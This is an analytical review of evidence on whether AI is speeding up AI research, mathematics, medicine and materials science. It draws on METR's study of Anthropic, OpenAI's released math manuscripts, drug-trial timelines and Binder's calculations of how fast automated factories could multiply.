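Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, gave various models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems better suited to catching researchers'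 mistakes than to replacing their judgement.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between a model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

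### What staff say they gain

The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. It is the respondents' median estimate of how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and the known difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

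The estimates have since tripled. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That is about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

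### The public measures of progress

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should improve faster. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The difference is too small to count as a break.

According to Anthropic, AI time horizons now double about every four months, down from seven. But much of this faster growth came before Claude wrote much code. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. The horizon therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year, when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code, and eightfold in the second.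 Three models are too few to establish that growth slowed, but the figures also don't show that AI sped it up.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning instead. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. According to the post, this spending can't keep growing so fast once it takes up a sizeable share of those budgets, so the trend will probably slow.

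Time horizons have also become hard to measure. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the upper end of what METR's test can measure without new tasks. Estimates of shorter horizons are rough too. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but the uncertainty range extended past 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025). For success 80% of the time, the horizon was 27 minutes.

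### Naam's argument

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues against a runaway loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be a little under twice as strong.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises Naam's argument that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each further gain in capability should speed up research less than the last. In Naam's view, faster progress would also require exponentially more computing power and money. Despite the automation so far, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up.

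The last point is the most direct evidence because it concerns results rather than activity. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, interpret the record differently, finding that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which also counts against an explosion.

One reply to Naam is that the effect takes time to appear, because Claude's work in one month goes into models that finish training later and are released later still. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, so the models on the market in September could reflect only a few months of heavier automation. Naam himself warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he called for better data.

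### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Some of that data appeared two months later. METR had spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing its staff. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that the true figure was between 1.3 and 3 times.

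The main evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased internal models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise no change in the rate, but he argues that the data with the internal models do not.

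This answers part of Naam's argument, because the public record he used didn't show the acceleration. The acceleration may also be increasing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, before METR estimated 1.9 times. But the three estimates share most of their data, and all of them fall within METR's confidence interval.

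A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not one of them. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

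Anthropic has set itself a threshold close to that figure, which it would reach when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. The range in the published evidence, 1.3 to 3, is too wide to show whether it has.

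METR also cautions that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. It adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

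Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. A loop strength of 0.45, lower than the 0.56 calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, would multiply the progress from added staff and chips by about 1.8, which matches METR's central estimate. The multiplier would then level off. A loop strong enough to sustain itself would also pass through 1.8 as progress sped up, so a single estimate cannot show which kind of loop is operating.

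The gap between this figure and the staff polls supports METR's doubts about self-reports. If people were 12 times as productive, very little of that gain would have shown up in the models. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the polls concern the newest model and the index covers a full year. Computing power and human review could explain more of it. Staff also told METR that AI still mainly assists researchers, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

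### What a break would look like

If the public frontier sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, the Epoch index would rise by about 30 points a year instead of 15. The best score would be nearly 4 points above the old trend after three months, and 7 to 8 points above it after six. Successive models sometimes differ by a single point, so one release would be weak evidence, but six months of results should make the change clear. If companies keep their best models internal, the speedup could take longer to show up in the index.

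Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would have to show the pace continuing to rise, from 30 points a year to 40 and then 60, while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. A steady 30 points a year would suggest a strong but limited loop. Time horizons could provide a second check if their doubling time fell from four months to two and then one, but METR would first have to add much longer tasks. In Anthropic's automation index, the clearest change would be work reaching AL5, but this would establish faster progress only if the models also improved faster.

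Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence needed to test METR's conclusions. The public report omits most of what METR considered most useful, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis. METR's investigation covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up too.

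The most useful release would be yearly figures from each company on its research staff, computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and the scores of its internal models. Outsiders could then estimate how much progress came from better methods rather than more chips, and whether the return to research was above 1. These figures would still leave out how much a better model adds to research effort, the step in the loop that nobody has measured. A company could measure it by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest and comparing the results. It would need to score finished improvements to models rather than code or experiments, and continue the comparison long enough for slow projects to produce results.

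## Case evidence from mathematics, medicine and materials

The tests and company records so far mostly concern AI research and programming. Whether AI would also speed up research in other fields, the second claim in the chain, depends partly on how much of a field's work is thinking. Pure mathematics needs hardly any physical work, so its 2026 results give an idea of the most that abundant AI reasoning can do. In medicine and materials science, people also have to make things, measure them and wait.

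### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, some of which are partial solutions. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That average may exclude failed attempts. If every attempt took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of reasoning for each group of results (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372), which is still very little for questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades.

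The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve quickly, even approximately. Another is a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers.

Nobody yet knows how many of the results are correct. The surest check is a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. At release, 127 of the 372 problems (34%) had Lean proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such proofs.

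OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Few people had studied the manuscripts by then, so these corrections are a poor guide to the total number of errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that haven't been verified in Lean.

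Correct results can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### A fixed set of open problems

OpenAI has not named the problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how hard the solved ones were. A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. The mathematician Terence Tao points out that many of the hundreds of questions Paul Erdős posed stayed open for decades because nobody seriously tried them (The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*). Some problems listed as open had already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but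 the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of these problems, had missed (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

Epoch AI has since built a test that avoids most of these difficulties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom selected for their interest and difficulty when 652 Erdős problems were open. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. An AI agent gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must write a complete proof or disproof of the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checks that the agent has proved the exact statement and added no assumptions.

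GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. But by 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

The figure of 17 counts solutions at any budget, including any that people found without AI, so the increase from two doesn't show how fast any one system improved. Still, a quarter of a deliberately hard set of problems was solved in about two months. Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. In January, a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems (The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026)).

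*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) comes closest to measuring a speed-up across mathematics as a whole. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, and with Claude's help, Pagel counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. In 2026 she counted 13 claimed solutions, all with AI, roughly a fourfold increase.

The count is rough because three of the 13 were not yet on Wikipedia's list, including a candidate theory in physics. One exceptional year is also too little evidence to tell whether the new pace will last. AI may be working through the famous problems that suit it best, just as the agents in METR's NanoGPT test found the easy improvements first.

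### Checking and understanding proofs

Before computers could check proofs, human referees often limited how quickly proofs could be verified. Thomas Hales' proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of review, the referees still could not certify the whole proof, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

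A much longer proof has now passed a check in a day. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof (Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Lean could have bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in every version. Alpöge estimates that a human-readable version of the proof would exceed 250,000 pages.

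A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. This takes far less work than checking a proof, because the statement can be short even when the proof is very long. For Epoch's test, software translated 17 of the problems into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

Writing the Lean proof need not take long either. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). But a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs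 (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). The computer had therefore not checked the paper's argument, which is what people would read to learn why the result holds.

Understanding a proof takes people much longer than verifying it. One senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each of the 722 manuscripts in the release, one person would need about 28 years to understand what OpenAI's model produced in weeks.

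This slows mathematics down less when the next researcher only needs to know that a theorem is true, because they can use a verified result immediately. For example, mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a correct proof of the hypothesis would confirm all of them at once. The delay is longer when researchers need a new technique, because they first have to find it in the proof.

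Researchers can build on an AI proof quickly when it is readable. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to Erdős' unit distance conjecture, and a week later human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture (The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026)). AI can also help make proofs readable. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem in January, people used AI tools to turn the formal proof into ordinary language and connect it to earlier work. Tao judged the result close to the standard of a research paper. If models become good at explaining proofs, understanding them may stop being the slow step, at least for other AI systems.

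New mathematics also takes time to reach the physical world. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) gives the example of compressed sensing, a method from the mid-2000s that lets an MRI machine construct an image from far fewer measurements. It has shortened scans that once took half an hour or more, but only after engineers built it into machines that hospitals could trust.

### The years in a drug programme

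In medicine, the physical steps take most of the time. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, broke a typical drug programme into stages:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Finding a promising molecule and refining it | 4.5 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 |
| Phase 1 trials, mainly of safety | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 trials, the first real test of whether the drug works | 2.5 |
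| Phase 3 trials, large enough to confirm it | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

If AI made the first stage of the 13.5-year programme instantaneous, nine years would remain and the programme would run 1.5 times as fast. A ten-year programme that spends three years on discovery would run about 1.4 times as fast if discovery were instantaneous. To make the 13.5-year programme three times as fast, companies and regulators would also have to halve the time taken by every later stage.

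These figures measure the delay before a drug reaches patients, not the number of drugs that arrive each year. If AI supplied ten times as many good molecules and hospitals could test them all at once, ten times as many drugs could eventually arrive each year, even if each still took nine years. The extra molecules would do little good, though, unless hospitals also had far more patients, doctors and money for trials.

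Better candidates would ease that shortage. Paul and colleagues put the chance of success at 54% in phase 1, 34% in phase 2, 70% in phase 3 and 91% at review. The overall chance is therefore about 12%, so companies have to start trials of eight or nine drugs for each one that reaches the market. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, the same number of phase 1 trials would yield twice as many new drugs, even if no trial got shorter.

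Trial results don't yet show such an improvement. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only four of ten had succeeded in phase 2. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%, so AI might have made no difference or doubled the chance of success. The results are consistent with AI being good at designing safe molecules with suitable drug properties, but no better than people at choosing which biological process to target.

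One of the phase 2 successes since then is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, the 18 people on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. The groups were small, and the trial was short for a disease that progresses over years. Larger trials have tested zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. In December 2025, Takeda reported that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials with more than a thousand patients in total. Its developers relied heavily on computers to design it, but more on physics simulations than on the kind of AI that writes code or proofs.

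Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He accepts that trials take time, but thinks many are slow because the drugs barely work. He is partly right on statistical grounds, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients, and smaller trials are cheaper and quicker to fill.

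The first COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly trials can finish when the effect is large and people urgently want the results. Regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, following a trial with more than 40,000 people. The companies overlapped the trial phases and began manufacturing before they had the results. But the trial could finish quickly because infections were common and appeared within weeks. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years could not finish that quickly, however well the drug worked.

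### Laboratories that run themselves

Materials researchers can at least automate the experiments. The best-known attempt is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays, while software interprets the measurements and chooses the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

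Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The predicted compounds were ordered, with each element in its own fixed positions. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known disordered compounds, in which different elements share positions at random. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the software had not considered the disordered versions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that people could have analysed the samples more carefully.

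The robots therefore worked quickly, but the measurements did not show what they had made. This resembles the problem with OpenAI's manuscripts, except that materials science has no equivalent of Lean, so a chemist who doubts a result may have to make a better sample and measure it again.

Later laboratories have sped up narrower tasks. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a system for making tiny semiconductor crystals that collects at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods. Those methods mixed the ingredients in a thin tube and waited up to an hour for the reaction to settle. The new system keeps changing the mixture and measures it as it flows past. The chemistry takes as long as before, but the system collects data while the reactions run. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5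 had designed about 36,000 reaction mixtures for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. That result covers one protein and one production method, and the laboratory could score every mixture automatically.

### A disowned study and two disputes over credit

A 2024 paper appeared to measure how much AI speeds up materials research. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to its 1,018 scientists in random order, and claimed that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Economists and journalists cited it widely.

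In 2025, MIT, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn (MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*). The paper therefore provides no evidence in either direction, and any estimate that relied on it needs other evidence. The paper had not passed peer review, and outsiders could not inspect the company's records. Much of the evidence from AI companies has the same two weaknesses, though that doesn't make it false.

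Disputes over credit also make a speed-up hard to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system, and a research group in Copenhagen has described its own earlier work on the same system. Timing the discovery from when Claude joined would leave out whatever that earlier work contributed. In the Navier–Stokes case, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the 88 hours leave out part of the work.

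### What simulation could replace

When thinking takes little time and effort, the steps that remain slow involve making something, measuring it or waiting for it to change. Simulation could replace some of these steps much more easily than others.

| Step | What takes the time | What simulation could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a molecule or material | Measuring many candidates | Much of the measuring, where predictions are accurate |
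| Making the chosen candidate | Finding a recipe, then carrying it out | Some failed recipes, but not the final one |
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | Measuring and waiting | Some tests, once regulators trust the predictions |
| Patient trials | Recruiting people and waiting for the disease to change | Some choices of dose and patient, but little of the waiting |
| Finding long-term effects | Waiting | Almost nothing without a reliable early sign |

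Accurate predictions need either well-understood physics or a large stock of measurements. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had determined over five decades, often with months of laboratory work for each. No comparable collection exists for how new drugs affect the whole human body. AI might learn more from fewer examples, and automated laboratories could collect data faster, but experiments would still have to supply that data before simulations could replace later experiments.

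An early sign can shorten the wait. Doctors can tell within weeks whether an HIV drug is working by measuring the amount of virus in the blood, so regulators don't make companies wait to see who falls ill. But an early sign can mislead if researchers have misunderstood the disease. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who didn't. A simulation that measured success by heart rhythm would have predicted a benefit.

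## Calculations of how fast automated factories could multiply

The third claim in the chain is that automated labour would multiply physical output. This does not depend on new discoveries, because an economy whose machines did all the work in mines, factories and building sites could grow just by making more machines.

### Why labour limits growth today

A company that builds a second factory also needs a second set of workers. It can hire them away from other companies, but a country can't manufacture workers, so beyond some point extra factories would stand idle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives this as the main reason Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. Most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out plant. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do people's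 work at a competitive cost.

If machines could do the workers' jobs, owners could keep reinvesting output in more machines. Suppose $1 of plant, including the robots that run it, produces 83 cents' worth of new plant each year, net of materials and wear. If the owners reinvest all of it as it comes in, the plant doubles in ln(2) ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.84 years, or about 10 months. If they reinvest half and consume the rest, it doubles in about 20 months, and if they reinvest only a fifth, in just over four years.

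Unlike research, where ideas get harder to find, automated factories can keep multiplying at the same rate without any invention, because the thousandth copy of a machine works as well as the first. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Industry faces other difficulties, such as poorer ores, slow construction and jobs that machines can't do.

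### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

The real value of the 83 cents is hard to find because robots need steel, electricity, chips and buildings, and the industries that supply these need machines of their own. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables to trace such connections. They list what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of output. Aluminium, for example, requires ore, electricity and machining. Companion tables give the buildings and machinery each industry owns and how fast they wear out. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

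The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy of automated factories can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and the machines never wear out. Making $100 of new machines a year takes $50 of steel and $50 of installed machines. Making that steel takes another $100 of installed machines. So $150 of installed machines produce $100 of new ones each year, which means the stock grows at 67% a year and doubles in a little over 12 months.

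The economy grows this fast only if a third of the machines make machines and two thirds make steel. If the machines were split evenly, steel would run short, half of the machines that make machines would sit idle, and growth would start at 50% a year. Von Neumann's rate therefore applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries, and a real economy would need time to reach that mix.

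### Binder's result

Binder applied this method to 402 American industries, using the production methods of 2017, the latest year with detailed tables. In his calculation, he replaced every worker with robots and computer chips and added the cost of making them. He estimated that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

These calculations estimate the maximum rate at which output could grow with given methods if machines could already do all the work. They do not forecast whether or when this will happen. Binder says that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He discussed the work in an interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). The forum user who reposted it commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

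Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the details, using a slightly different set of 398 industries. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds one complication to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plant used as today | Plant running day and night, with realistic stoppages | Plant that never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
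| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption of a little under half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The one-year doubling time therefore depends on owners reinvesting everything and running their factories for many more hours than they do now. If factories kept today's working hours and a little under half of output were consumed, a much smaller share than Americans consume now, output would double in about three years. That is still about ten times as fast as the American economy grows today.

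Robots make up surprisingly little of the total. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would repay its cost in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a $100,000 robot and calculates that it would pay for itself in under six months. It adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their own earnings would allow.

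But payback times like these are a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could grow, because they are based on today's wages and include only the cost of the robot. An economy that doubles also has to double its steelworks, power stations and buildings. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, robots and data centres account for about 2% of output, while construction and machinery account for more than a third.

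For this reason Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much. His own tables show a larger effect than he suggests. The doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 with plant used as it is today, and from 0.9 years to 1.5 with plant running day and night.

### Getting there from today's economy

How sharp the change would be depends more on how long the economy takes to reach its final growth rate than on the rate itself. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output now but 17% in the mix of output that would grow fastest, so the economy would first have to build more of the machines that make other machines.

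The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly the share the United States now spends on physical investment, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the automated sector can make up a factor of 130 in seven doublings of about a year each.

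A more detailed version covers 71 industries. An imaginary planner keeps consumption at today's level and invests to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because today's output is so small. Construction takes longer. Utilities, which supply the electricity, are the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of buildings and equipment for each unit of output.

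| Utilities output, compared with today | Plant used as today | Plant running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays and any rise in consumption. If both are included and plant runs day and night, the first doubling takes four to five years in the most plausible cases. For example, if the economy saves half its output and new plant takes half a year to come into use, utilities output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Binder concludes that total production would take several years to double, and electricity would double in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

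A four-year doubling followed by a two-year one would be a sharp break, by historical standards, from growth of 2% or 3% a year. But if world output followed the same path, the transition would count as slow on Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling would come before any one-year doubling. Governments would have several years of extraordinary growth to react.

They might not see abundance in those years. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would therefore become more expensive at first, and factories might even hire more people.

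The path is idealised, mostly in ways that make it too fast. The planner knows what every industry will need and never builds the wrong plant. In the fastest case, the economy saves nearly 90% of its output by the fourth year, which no real country would do, as the series acknowledges. The path also begins only once machines can do everything, and the series acknowledges that investors might take a while to respond. But companies would probably automate some industries earlier and begin expanding the industries that make machines, so part of the transition might be over before machines can do everything. Output would then rise more gradually, but the last part of the transition could come sooner.

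### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts earlier, when AI can do the thinking but robots can't yet do the physical work. It divides the industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while AI watches what they do, advises them and coordinates large projects. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. The number of manual workers would also double as office workers whose jobs AI had taken over moved into manual work. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelvefold, which Forethought rounds down to tenfold. According to a forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this could happen within a few years.

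This is the least convincing of the estimates, because it assumes that output rises in proportion to labour. Doubling the number of workers without adding machines would less than double output. Suppose the stock of machines stays fixed and a 1% increase in effective labour raises output by 0.6%, roughly labour's share of income. A twelvefold increase in effective labour would then multiply output by 4.4. The true figure could be higher, because better management would also get more out of the machines.

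The threefold gain from better organisation also looks high. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. It assumes that AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants, since the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. A tenfold rise in physical output would also need far more energy, but in Binder's model utilities can't even double their output within two years of full automation.

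In the second stage, robots replace human workers completely. If a group of factories could together make every part they need, no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast such factories could multiply with today's physical technology.

The first calculation compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, every $5.40 of plant in American manufacturing produced about $2.60 of value, so at that rate plant would take about two years to produce its own value, and so to double. Doubling could take longer because human labour contributed much of that value and new factories take time to build, but automated factories could shorten it by running at night. Forethought thinks that better direction by AI could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

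The second method, which Forethought gives less weight, starts from a $100,000 robot that does the work of an American labourer earning $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours as the average person and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots that fast, companies would have to build new factories in weeks and recover their cost in months instead of ten years. Allowing for this lengthens the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking from robot production shortens it to about one year.

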